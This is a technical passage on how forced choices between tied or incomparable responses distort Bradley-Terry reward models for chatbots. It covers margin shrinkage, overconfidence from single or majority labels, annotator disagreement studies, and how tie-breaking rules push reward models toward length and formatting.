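When a pair of responses receives two opposite labels, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the margin m sum to tanh(m/2), which is zero only when m = 0. At m = 1 the sum is 0.46, so training lowers the margin, and at m = −1 it is −0.46, so training raises it. Two opposite labels therefore cancel only if the model already scores the responses equally, and otherwise they move it towards equal scores. Christiano and colleagues' target of one half for ties gives half this derivative, so two opposite forced labels have the same effect on the margin as two reported ties.

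Most pairs, however, enter training with a single winner. If the only label on the passport pair is "B", that label keeps lowering the margin, but its gradient shrinks as the margin falls. Only other pairs that share features with this one can offset that gradient.

Suppose a dataset contains many incomparable pairs in which only one response has a bulleted list, and the reward model can tell the two responses apart only by adding a bonus w for the list. If the response with the list wins a share q of these pairs, the average derivative of the loss with respect to w is σ(w) − q, so training stops changing w when σ(w) = q. If annotators break ties with a fair coin, w settles at 0 and the list adds nothing to the reward. If they share a rule that favours the list 80% of the time, w settles at 1.39.

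Labels chosen by coin flip rarely split exactly in half. Among 100 such pairs, a 55–45 split would be unremarkable and would give the list a bonus of 0.20. Among 10,000 pairs, an equally unremarkable split would give a bonus of about 0.02. Training on the same pairs again doesn't remove the bonus, because the labels don't change.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated fixed labels of this kind by drawing 300,000 labels once from a Bradley-Terry model. Of these, 33.6% differed from the labels that the true scores alone would have given. The relationship under study still held but fitted less tightly, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

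### Why close pairs dominate late in training

At the start of training, most of a reward model's margins are near 0, so most labels push with a strength of about 0.5. As the model learns to recognise the better response in decisive pairs, their margins grow and their labels push less. At a margin of 3, the strength is only 0.047. An incomparable pair with a margin of 0 still pushes with a strength of 0.5, whichever response the label marks as better.

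In a dataset of 800 decisive pairs at a margin of 3 and 200 incomparable pairs at a margin of 0, the incomparable pairs make up a fifth of the data but contribute 73% of the total gradient magnitude. If their labels are random, most of their gradients cancel and the rest makes the training steps noisier. If annotators use the same tie-breaker, the gradients add up, and the model soon learns more from the tie-breaker than from the decisive pairs.

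*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this weighting as "implicit hard-example mining", since it concentrates training on pairs that the model can't yet separate. That is useful when one response really is better and the model hasn't learned why, but an incomparable pair has no better response to learn. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) make a similar point in *Learning Where It Matters*, that a pair with a low margin may be an informative hard example or a product of noise or length bias, and the loss can give either a large update.

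The gradient is larger still when the label contradicts the model. At a margin of −3 for the labelled winner, its magnitude is 0.95. An annotator's random choice of B would therefore cause a large update in a model that has learned to penalise wrong fees.

The size of the model's update also depends on how different the two responses are. The full gradient is the derivative above multiplied by the gradient of the margin with respect to the model's parameters. Among pairs with nearly the same margin, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *When Distance Distracts* that the gradient grew with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. A short paragraph and a bulleted list are probably further apart than two paraphrases, so forced labels on incomparable pairs like the passport example may change the model more than forced labels on equal pairs.

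Xie and colleagues correct for this by dividing each pair's weight by the distance. The correction improved reward models most on reasoning problems, where one small error can separate a right answer from a wrong one. It could make reward models worse on a dataset with many pairs of nearly identical, equally good responses, because it would give more weight to their random labels.

### How random tie-breaking shrinks margins

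To work out what random labels do to the fitted margins, one needs a model of when annotators see a tie. The statisticians Rao and Kupper published one in 1967. It adds a number θ, which is at least 1, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−m))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^m)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

With θ = 1 there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. A larger θ makes ties more common, especially when m is near 0.

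Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, suppose that annotators follow this model but have to name a winner, and that they settle each tie with a fair coin. A then wins with probability P(A wins) + ½P(tie). With enough labels, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss will match that probability, so its margin m̂ satisfies

σ(m̂) = P(A wins) + ½P(tie)

Solving for m̂ gives

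m̂ = m + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−m)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−m))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to m, so the learned margin is closer to zero than the true one.

When θ = 5 and the true margin is 1, A wins outright with probability 0.352, B wins with probability 0.069, and the annotator sees a tie with probability 0.579. After coin flips settle the ties, A wins 0.642 of the labels. A Bradley-Terry model reproduces that rate with a margin of log(0.642/0.358), or 0.58. The other values in this table come from the same formula.

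| θ | Ties when the true margin is 0 | Learned margin if the true margin is 1 | Learned margin if the true margin is 3 | Most a margin can shrink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 33% | 0.90 | 2.80 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.58 | 2.15 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.36 | 1.60 | 1.62 |

The shrinkage never changes which response scores higher, but it reduces small margins by a larger proportion than large ones. With θ = 5, a true margin of 1 shrinks by 42% and a true margin of 3 by 28%, so the chatbot gets too little reward for modest improvements relative to large ones. A developer could weaken the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point, but this would fully compensate only if every margin shrank by the same proportion.

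The learned margin of 0.58 predicts the forced labels correctly, and is too small only as an estimate of the margin in Rao and Kupper's model. Discarding the ties, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, would produce an overestimate. A wins about five times as often as B among the remaining labels, so a Bradley-Terry model would learn a margin of 1.64.

A reward model usually can't match all the margins in the theorem at once. Suppose three responses to one prompt have true scores of 0, 1 and 2, again with θ = 5. The formula gives a margin of 0.58 between neighbours and 1.30 between the best and worst, but two steps of 0.58 add up to only 1.17. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best compromise is about 0.62 per step. The margins still shrink in this example, though not by exactly the amount in the formula.

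The result also applies to the average over many labels, so a flexible model can still memorise one forced label and give that pair a very large margin.

Liu and colleagues checked the effect in a simulation. They generated a random "true" reward function, labelled pairs according to Rao and Kupper's model, and trained two copies of the same neural network. One copy learned from the ties as ties, while the other used the Bradley-Terry loss, with a coin flip choosing the winner of each tied pair. The coin-flip network's margins were further from the true ones, by an average of 0.0206 when θ was 2, 0.0237 when it was 5 and 0.0353 when it was 10.

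The simulation agrees with the theorem in direction but not closely in size. At any given true margin, the formula predicts six to seven times as much shrinkage for θ = 10 as for θ = 2, while the simulated gap grew only by a factor of 1.7. The simulated gap is a difference between two networks' errors, so other errors in either network could hide much of the shrinkage. The simulation also favours the tie model because that model generated the labels.

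It is unclear how large θ is for real annotators. Liu and colleagues point to pairs in Anthropic's dataset for which the margin, averaged over ten reward models, was close to zero. In one pair, the user asked for help with a running routine, the two responses were different clarifying questions, and the average margin was 0.0027. Such pairs may well be ties, but a margin near zero could also come from a disputed pair, or from a model that hasn't learned to tell the responses apart.

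They also asked two language models whether the responses in each pair were equally good. One answered yes for 847 of more than 160,000 pairs (about 0.5%), and the other for 3,553 (about 2%). Taken at face value, these rates imply a θ close to 1 and almost no shrinkage. By comparison, even with θ = 2, Rao and Kupper's model predicts ties on 7% of pairs with a true margin of 3, and on a higher share of closer pairs. But AI judges may report ties less often than people do, and asking whether responses are equally good misses incomparable pairs such as the passport pair, where the right answer is "no" even though neither response is better.

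### Experiments with random labels

Researchers have tested the effect of random labels on reward models more directly, usually by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of training pairs. If annotators make forced choices by coin flip, the equivalent swap rate is half the share of forced choices, because a coin flip gives the original label half the time. Flipping a coin on 40% of pairs therefore changes about 20% of the dataset's labels, and a 50% swap rate corresponds to a dataset labelled entirely by coin flips.

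In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on three datasets with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. Cho and colleagues compared random flips with flips that favoured shorter responses, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the chatbot itself instead of a separate reward model. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

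| Training data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, random flips (Zhang and colleagues) | 68.05 | 66.47 | 59.99 |
| UltraFeedback, random flips (Zhang and colleagues) | 72.60 | 67.26 | 62.60 |
| Skywork, random flips (Zhang and colleagues) | 83.85 | 69.41 | 60.60 |
| Anthropic, random flips (Cho and colleagues) | 63.3 | 62.9 | 57.0 |
| Anthropic, flips by length (Cho and colleagues) | 63.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

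On Anthropic's data, flipping a fifth of the labels at random lowered test scores by less than two points in both studies. The same rate of flipping lowered the score by more than 14 points on Skywork, a carefully curated dataset. The Skywork model was tested on pairs from RewardBench, a separate benchmark, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense that random flips would do more damage to cleaner labels.

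The length rule reduced accuracy far more than random flips did. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by 1 point under random flips and by 11.6 points under the length rule. Accuracy under the length rule recovered slightly at 20%, so the exact figures are probably noisy. The experiment probably overstates the harm a shared tie-breaker would do at the same rate, because the flips overturned real preferences, while a tie-breaker decides only pairs without a winner. Accuracy also fell sharply as flips became more common in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), where the chance of a flip depended on features of the pair, including length.

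Swapped labels can shrink a reward model's average margin well before they greatly reduce its accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%. Wu estimates that the average margin on test pairs halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

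That is roughly what we would expect from the loss. If a share f of labels is swapped, a response that should win with probability p wins with probability (1 − f)p + f(1 − p). For weak preferences, this multiplies the reward margin that fits the labels by about 1 − 2f. A swap rate of 25%, which lies between Wu's two estimates, therefore roughly halves the margin.

Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses and then scored the choice with a model trained on the original labels. At a 50% swap rate, the chosen responses were no better than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores for its choices still rose with the number of responses, but this would happen with any scoring rule because the highest score tends to rise as the set grows.

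Reward scores still correlated with length after training on random labels, but this is weak evidence that random labels alone create a preference for length. Wu reports that the correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with random ones, though the first figure is a linear correlation and the second is a rank correlation. The linear correlation rose to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were swapped, then fell to 0.15 at 50%, where the labels are random.

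Another of Wu's experiments is harder to reconcile with the theory. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the model's ability to rank responses, while swapping those on the 30% with the highest margins did much less harm. If the low-margin pairs had been ties settled by coin flips, swapping their labels would have made no difference on average, because a swapped coin flip is still random. Their labels must therefore have contained real information. Surprisingly, they seem to have mattered more than the labels on the clearest pairs, and this result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

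*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of swapping them, which is closer to what an undecided annotator does. It used NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, with preferences from −3 to 3, and a loss designed for graded preferences. Replacing 25% of the labels lowered the average RewardBench score from 0.843 to 0.804. The score fell to 0.757 at 50%, 0.722 at 75% and 0.532 at 100%, which is close to chance.

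They also tried moving labels one step up or down at random. For a pair labelled 0, this is the same as settling a forced choice with a coin flip, because the tie becomes a slight preference for one response or the other. Even after they moved every label in the dataset, the score was 0.846, about the same as before. A one-step move can create or erase a slight preference but never reverses one, so this is encouraging evidence that coin flips on ties do little harm to the ranking of decisive pairs. However, they used a loss that can adapt to blurred preference levels, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss might perform less well.

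### Random errors and incomparable pairs

More annotators would outvote a mistakenly swapped label on a decisive pair, but they couldn't correct a coin-flip label on an incomparable pair, because the opposite label would have been no more correct. Collecting more labels for an incomparable pair would only bring the vote closer to even.

Random swaps also affect pairs that annotators find easy. If 20% of all labels are swapped, even an obviously better response wins only 80% of the time, which caps the learned margin at 1.39. In Rao and Kupper's model, ties become rare as the true margin grows, so learned margins can keep growing. Experiments with uniform swaps therefore exaggerate the effect of random tie-breaking on clear preferences.

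Rao and Kupper's model doesn't fit incomparable pairs either, because it makes the chance of a tie depend only on the difference between two scores. An annotator may prefer A+, the passport answer with its typo corrected, to A almost every time and still find A+ and B incomparable. With θ = 5, A+ needs a score about 3.8 points above A's to win 90% of their comparisons. If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that A+ will also beat B 90% of the time. The shrinkage theorem therefore applies better to responses that are close in quality than to responses that fail in different ways.

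Some evidence comes from pairs that were difficult even without altered labels. Zhang and colleagues tracked each pair's loss across several rounds of training and called a pair "ambiguous" if its loss varied widely and the model's predictions were nearly random. They inspected these pairs and found a number that people would struggle to decide. They then trained reward models on different subsets of Anthropic's helpfulness data and used each model to train a chatbot. With GPT-4 as the judge, the chatbot from the ambiguous pairs won 25.3% of comparisons and lost 47.4%, while the one from pairs with consistently low loss won 40.7% and lost 21.6%.

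Ambiguous pairs evidently make poor training data on their own, but this doesn't show how much harm they do when mixed with decisive pairs. Some pairs classed as ambiguous may instead be disputed, or decisive but hard for the model. Accuracy tests can't measure the harm, because they count how often a model picks the recorded winner. Either choice is arbitrary on an incomparable pair, so a test should check whether the model keeps the margin small.

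## Why the reward model becomes overconfident on pairs without a winner

A reward model is overconfident about a pair if its margin predicts a more lopsided vote than annotators would give. If annotators find the passport answers incomparable and choose at random, the correct margin is 0, but a margin of 2 would predict that 88% of them pick A. This error can occur even though random tie-breaking shrinks margins on average, because that average is over many labels and a typical training pair has only one.

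### A single label has no best margin

Suppose the passport pair occurs once in the training data, with a label for A. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. It never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers it a little further.

To see how fast the margin grows, suppose the model can change it without affecting any other pair. The label pushes m up with strength σ(−m), so if m starts at 0 and training takes very small steps,

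m + e^m = 1 + t

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Reaching a margin of 3 takes about 8 times as long as reaching 1, and reaching 5 takes about 56 times as long. The growth slows down a lot, but it stops only when training does.

One label for B would change this. If k of n labels favour A, the loss is lowest at

m = log(k / (n − k))

which is finite as long as each response has won at least once. With one label for each response, the best margin is 0. A single label is always unanimous, however, so the loss treats one annotator's coin flip as proof that A would win every time.

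Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, follow the argument through to the chatbot. Let β be the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point, and let π₀ be the probabilities it gave to responses at that point. The chatbot that best trades off reward against the penalty satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × e^(m/β)

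If the two answers were equally likely at the start and β is 1, a margin of 3 makes A about 20 times as likely as B. Doubling β reduces this to about 4.5 times. But if A always beats B in the data, the margin that best fits the data is infinite, and the optimal chatbot never writes B, whatever the value of β. The penalty therefore has the least effect where the labels look most certain.

The labels for a pair are often unanimous even when annotators in general disagree. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A, so that the correct margin is 1.39. Three annotators will all choose A about 51% of the time, and the margin that best fits those labels is infinite. With only one annotator, the best-fitting margin is always infinite, and one time in five it favors B.

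The argument applies most directly to DPO, which has no separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) as an alternative, which *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes as a way to mitigate overfitting in methods that rely on the Bradley-Terry model. IPO rewards the chatbot for its probability of winning a comparison instead of its margin. That probability can't exceed 1, so even a certain win earns only a limited reward, and the penalty remains effective.

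A separately trained reward model usually fails to fit every label exactly, because its parameters affect many pairs at once and developers stop training early. This gives it some protection against overconfidence, but it can still overfit quickly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their InstructGPT reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, because each response then appeared in several separate updates. They avoided this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt in the same update.

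### How margins can be too small and too large

A dataset might contain 1,000 incomparable pairs, each with a bulleted list in one response and a single label chosen by coin flip. As before, a model that can tell the responses apart only by the list keeps its margins close to 0. A second model, which can memorise every pair, might reach a margin of 3 in favour of each recorded winner. About 500 of these margins favour the response with the list and about 500 favour the other, so the average margin in favour of the list is still about 0. But the model gives each of the 1,000 arbitrary winners a 95% chance of winning. The average margin can therefore shrink, as the theorem for coin-flip ties requires, while the margins on individual pairs are far too large.

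If annotators share a rule and pick the list 80% of the time, the errors no longer cancel. The model that memorises would favour the list by a margin of 3 on 800 pairs and the other response by 3 on the remaining 200. Its average margin would be 1.8 in favour of the list, compared with the simpler model's bonus of 1.39.

How much memorised margins matter depends on the training method. DPO directly changes the chatbot's probabilities for the labelled responses. In RLHF with a separate reward model, the chatbot writes new responses, so a memorised margin has an effect only if it also changes the scores of responses similar to the labelled ones.

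### What a majority vote hides

Many developers collect several labels per pair and train on the majority's choice. If three annotators choose at random, one response always wins the majority, and all three agree a quarter of the time. The reward model is trained on the same label whether the vote was unanimous or two to one.

A majority vote also exaggerates any lean among annotators. If 60% of a large pool of annotators would pick the response with a list, a majority vote of three picks it 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote of five picks it 68.3% of the time. The table gives the margin that a Bradley-Terry model would learn from many such pairs if it could tell the responses apart only by the list.

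| Share of annotators who pick the list | One annotator per pair | Majority of three | Majority of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 2.79 |

Adding annotators makes the overconfidence worse. With 101 annotators per pair, a response that each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing wins the majority vote 98% of the time, and the reward model learns a margin of about 3.9. That margin is reasonable if the goal is to predict which response most people would choose, but a developer who reads it as a measure of how much better the response is will be badly misled.

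When annotators choose purely at random, majority voting leaves the learned margin at 0 on average. But it amplifies any tie-breaker they share and, on disputed pairs, the larger camp's preference. The reward model can't distinguish these two cases, because the list response usually wins the vote in both.

### How often annotators disagree, and why

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurements of this problem. The team obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined labels. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs left out of the published version of HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets.

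| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| What annotators record | A slight or significant preference, or a tie | A helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each response |
| Diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Significant preferences for both responses | 11% | 15% |

A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about the winner, unless all of them reported only ties or slight preferences. For HelpSteer2, the researchers compared the two responses' helpfulness scores, treating a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

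MultiPref's annotators could report a tie, and HelpSteer2's could give both responses the same score, so a developer can see which pairs annotators couldn't separate. A forced-choice project would have recorded a winner for each of those pairs.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset. A pair can fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

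| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and hallucinations | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. In a HelpSteer2 example, the user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response describes itself as a robust database and the other prints a command prompt, and both are sensible readings of the request.

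Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator error. The examples support this, but the researchers inferred the causes from reading the pairs, without asking the annotators. They agreed moderately with each other about the causes, with a Cohen's κ (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. No annotator labelled the same pair twice, so some who appeared to have different tastes might have chosen differently on another day. Others may have found the responses incomparable and picked one anyway, though they could have reported a tie.

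The prominence of verbosity shows that annotators can generally choose longer responses and still often disagree about length on particular pairs. If a majority vote settles these disagreements, the training data omits the votes of the minority who wanted the shorter response.

### The margins on diverging pairs and ties

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They trained some on the majority's label for each pair and others on every annotator's label as a separate example, then tested each model on 500 held-out pairs. A pair is an "agreed preference" if no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and an "agreed tie" if most annotators called it a tie. The table gives the average probability that the Bradley-Terry models assigned to a win for the higher-scoring response.

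| | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed preferences | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Agreed ties | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The researchers report that the models favored one response by similar margins whether annotators disagreed or agreed, even when the models had learned from every annotator's label.

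In this measure, the "chosen" response is the one the model scored higher, regardless of which one people preferred, so its probability can't fall below 0.5. A model with no systematic preference on tied pairs would still average more than 0.5 if its margins varied at all. If those margins followed a bell curve centred on 0, a standard deviation of about 0.9 would produce the 0.66. The figure could therefore reflect either a systematic preference, such as one for longer responses, or scattered errors in both directions.

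The margins on agreed ties are too large. The probability the model predicts on these ties corresponds to a constant margin of about 0.66, compared with about 1.32 for agreed preferences. By this conversion, the model treats a typical tie as if one response had half the advantage of a clear winner.

Training on every label brought the two MultiPref figures down to the equivalent of 0.32 and 0.71. Majority voting evidently adds confidence, as expected from the calculation above, though the difference on HelpSteer2 was much smaller. But the margin on ties was still nearly half the margin on agreed preferences, so the model had become less confident overall without getting much better at distinguishing pairs that have a winner from pairs that don't.

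The models had never seen the test pairs, so memorisation can't directly explain these results. They must have learned something from other pairs, such as a preference for detail, and applied it to the test pairs. Memorising arbitrary labels could still contribute by adding scatter to the scores of new responses.

The researchers also trained models on HelpSteer2 to predict each response's helpfulness score directly. With combined labels, the average gap between the two predicted scores was 1.57 for agreed preferences, 0.86 for agreed ties and 1.22 for all diverging pairs, which is almost exactly halfway between the other two. The gap rose to 1.34 for pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in both directions, although a large gap is hardest to justify for those pairs.

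Larger models had the same difficulty with ties. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model gave the response it preferred an average win probability of 0.84 on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.76 on pairs they agreed were tied. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model had average score differences of 7.33 and 3.48 on the same two groups. Nemotron separated ties from clear preferences more sharply, but its scores use a different scale, so 3.48 isn't necessarily a more serious error than Skywork's 0.76.

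Replacing people with an AI judge wouldn't restore the missing uncertainty. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed, almost the same as the 73.1% where they agreed on a winner. It picked one on only 42.6% of the pairs where they agreed on a tie, so it could recognise some ties but not disagreement.

### Tests with several right answers

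*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a "Ties" subset that, unlike an accuracy test, takes the size of the margin into account. Each question, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", has many correct answers, and the reward model scores several right and wrong ones. It should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers should be smaller than the gap separating right from wrong.

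Comparing the two gaps is a good test of a reward model, because multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change the outcome. But "red" and "blue" are equally good answers to the rainbow question, so the subset tests how a model scores equal responses, not incomparable ones. A model could do well on it and still strongly favour one of the passport answers.

The problem also occurs in reward models for video. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which describes a reward model from Tencent for generated videos, reports that the Bradley-Terry loss often gives tied pairs "sizeable reward margins" and fails to distinguish them from decisive preferences. The paper uses this to motivate a loss that includes ties, with the same formula as Rao and Kupper's and θ set to 5. It gives no figures for the margins on ties, so this is a report from practice rather than a measurement.

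Their ties do include something close to incomparable pairs. Five annotators scored each video from 1 to 3 on how well it matched the prompt, how well it moved and how good it looked. The researchers doubled the first two scores, added up all three, and called a pair a tie if the totals differed by at most one point. Suppose one video scores 3 for matching the prompt, 2 for movement and 2 for looks, while the other scores 2, 3 and 2. Both total 12, so the pair counts as a tie even though each video is better in one respect.

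Cheng and colleagues also found that margins could grow too large on easy pairs, which in their case matched real videos against generated ones. They say the model learned to separate these by superficial flaws and became worse at finer distinctions. They capped the margin on easy pairs at a running average of the margin on harder ones, so that a pair above the cap no longer affected training. Accuracy on a test set that included ties was 72.24% with the cap and 62.15% without it. The easy pairs had clear winners, so the experiment doesn't show that a cap would fix margins on ties, but it suggests that letting margins grow can reduce accuracy even when the labels are right.

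### Giving each response a mean and a variance

A single score per response can't distinguish two responses that everyone finds equally good from two that split people evenly, since the margin between the scores should be 0 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model that outputs a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, where σ represents how much annotators' judgements of that response vary.

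The model treats each annotator's scores for A and B as random draws from these distributions. The difference between the scores then follows a bell curve with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores. The researchers based it on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, reasoning that people score similar responses alike. They used ρ only in training.

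A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of annotators who choose that label. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until these predictions match the annotators' actual labels as closely as possible.

Suppose A and B have the same mean and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If both are 1, it predicts 28% ties, with 14% significantly preferring A and 14% significantly preferring B. A standard reward model would give both pairs a margin of 0.

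To detect pairs with significant preferences in both directions, the researchers looked for large standard deviations and a small difference between the means. For the standard models, they used a small margin as the sign of disagreement. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair with such preferences as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without them. Random guessing would score 0.5.

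| Reward model | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 AUROC | MultiPref accuracy | HelpSteer2 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 0.663 | 0.683 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 0.648 | 0.678 |
| Mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 | 0.664 | 0.684 |
| Probabilities of each score from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 | – | 0.659 |

A small margin from a standard model did not help identify divisive pairs. If the 500 MultiPref test pairs were typical of the dataset, only about 55 of them were divisive in this sense, so the model's score could have fallen below 0.5 by chance. The mean-variance model did better without losing accuracy, but its score was still only 0.615, which means it would rank the wrong pair as more divisive nearly four times in ten.

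On HelpSteer2, the model that best detected disagreement predicted how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5, though it was somewhat less accurate. It flagged responses likely to receive both very low and very high scores.

Both methods rely on annotations that a forced choice wouldn't provide. If a model estimates that A's mean score is 1 higher than B's and that the difference has a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that A wins 69% of the time. Halving both numbers gives the same prediction, so labels that record only the winner of that pair can't show which estimates are right. An earlier mean-variance model, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, reached an AUROC of only 0.549 on MultiPref, and its accuracy fell to 0.533, not far above chance. It also treated the two responses' scores as independent, so the missing information may not be the only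 reason it did worse.

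## How length and formatting become the deciding features

If a reward model is trained only on incomparable pairs, and annotators favour the response with a list 80% of the time, the model gives lists a bonus of 1.39. Real datasets also contain decisive pairs, where quality usually picks the winner, which limits the weight a tie-breaker can gain. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the weight that remains.

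### Two routes to a weight on length

Moya and colleagues analyse DPO for a chatbot that ranks responses by a weighted sum of features. The DPO loss here has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum, so their result also applies to that reward model.

Suppose the reward model uses only two features, quality (Q) and length (L). For each training pair, subtract the loser's value of each feature from the winner's. Write M_Q and M_L for the averages of these differences, S_QQ and S_LL for the averages of their squares, and S_QL for the average of their product. If margins are small, σ(m) is close to 1/2 + m/4, and the loss is lowest when the weights satisfy

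w_Q × S_QQ + w_L × S_QL = 2M_Q

w_Q × S_QL + w_L × S_LL = 2M_L

Solving for the weight on length gives

w_L = 2(S_QQ × M_L − S_QL × M_Q) / (S_QQ × S_LL − S_QL²)

Moya and colleagues conclude in Theorem 4.1 of their paper that a reward model generally gives length some weight in two situations. In the first, which they call "mean spurious bias", winners are longer than losers on average, so M_L is not zero. In the second, which they call "correlation leakage", differences in length correlate with differences in quality, so S_QL is not zero.

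Because the S_QL term is subtracted, the formula gives length a negative weight when longer responses tend to be better but winners are not longer than losers on average. In that case, annotators must have been penalizing length.

The paper assumes that changing a response's length without changing its quality would never change the label. Annotators who break ties by length violate this assumption, but the formula still applies because its derivation uses only the averages above, regardless of why the annotators chose as they did. Moya and colleagues also point out that the theory doesn't need annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The assumption about length instead serves to establish that the correct weight on length is zero. A developer who doesn't want length to decide close comparisons can adopt that standard even though the annotators didn't.

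### An example with 30% incomparable pairs

Suppose 30% of the pairs in a dataset are incomparable, and the longer response is preferred in 70% of those pairs. In the other 70% of the dataset, the better response is preferred 85% of the time, and length is unrelated to both quality and the label.

Count the difference in quality as 1 if the better response won, −1 if the worse one won, and 0 if the pair is incomparable. Count the difference in length as 1 if the longer response won and −1 if the shorter one did. Then

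M_L = 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.12

M_Q = 0.7 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.49

S_QQ is 0.7, S_LL is 1 and S_QL is 0. Without the factor of 2 that both weights share, the weight on length is 0.12 and the weight on quality is 0.49/0.7 = 0.70. The weight on length is therefore 0.17 times the weight on quality. If annotators had decided the incomparable pairs by flipping a fair coin, M_L and the weight on length would both be zero.

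These figures are illustrative, because the formula assumes small margins. The straight-line approximation to σ is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, but by about 0.12 at a margin of 2. The largest margin here is 1.64, including the factor of 2. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss exactly gives weights of 0.37 and 1.78, a ratio of 0.21, so the approximation slightly understates the problem.

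The longer response wins 70% of incomparable pairs, but a reward model with a length bonus of 0.37 predicts only 59%. The bonus is this low because the model also trains on decisive pairs, where length doesn't help predict the winner.

In real data, longer responses are often also better. The next table applies the formula to a few variations, again without the factor of 2.

| Longer response wins an incomparable pair | Longer response is the better one in a decisive pair | Weight on length | Weight on quality |
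| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 80% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 70%, then balanced by length | 80% | −0.16 | 0.61 |

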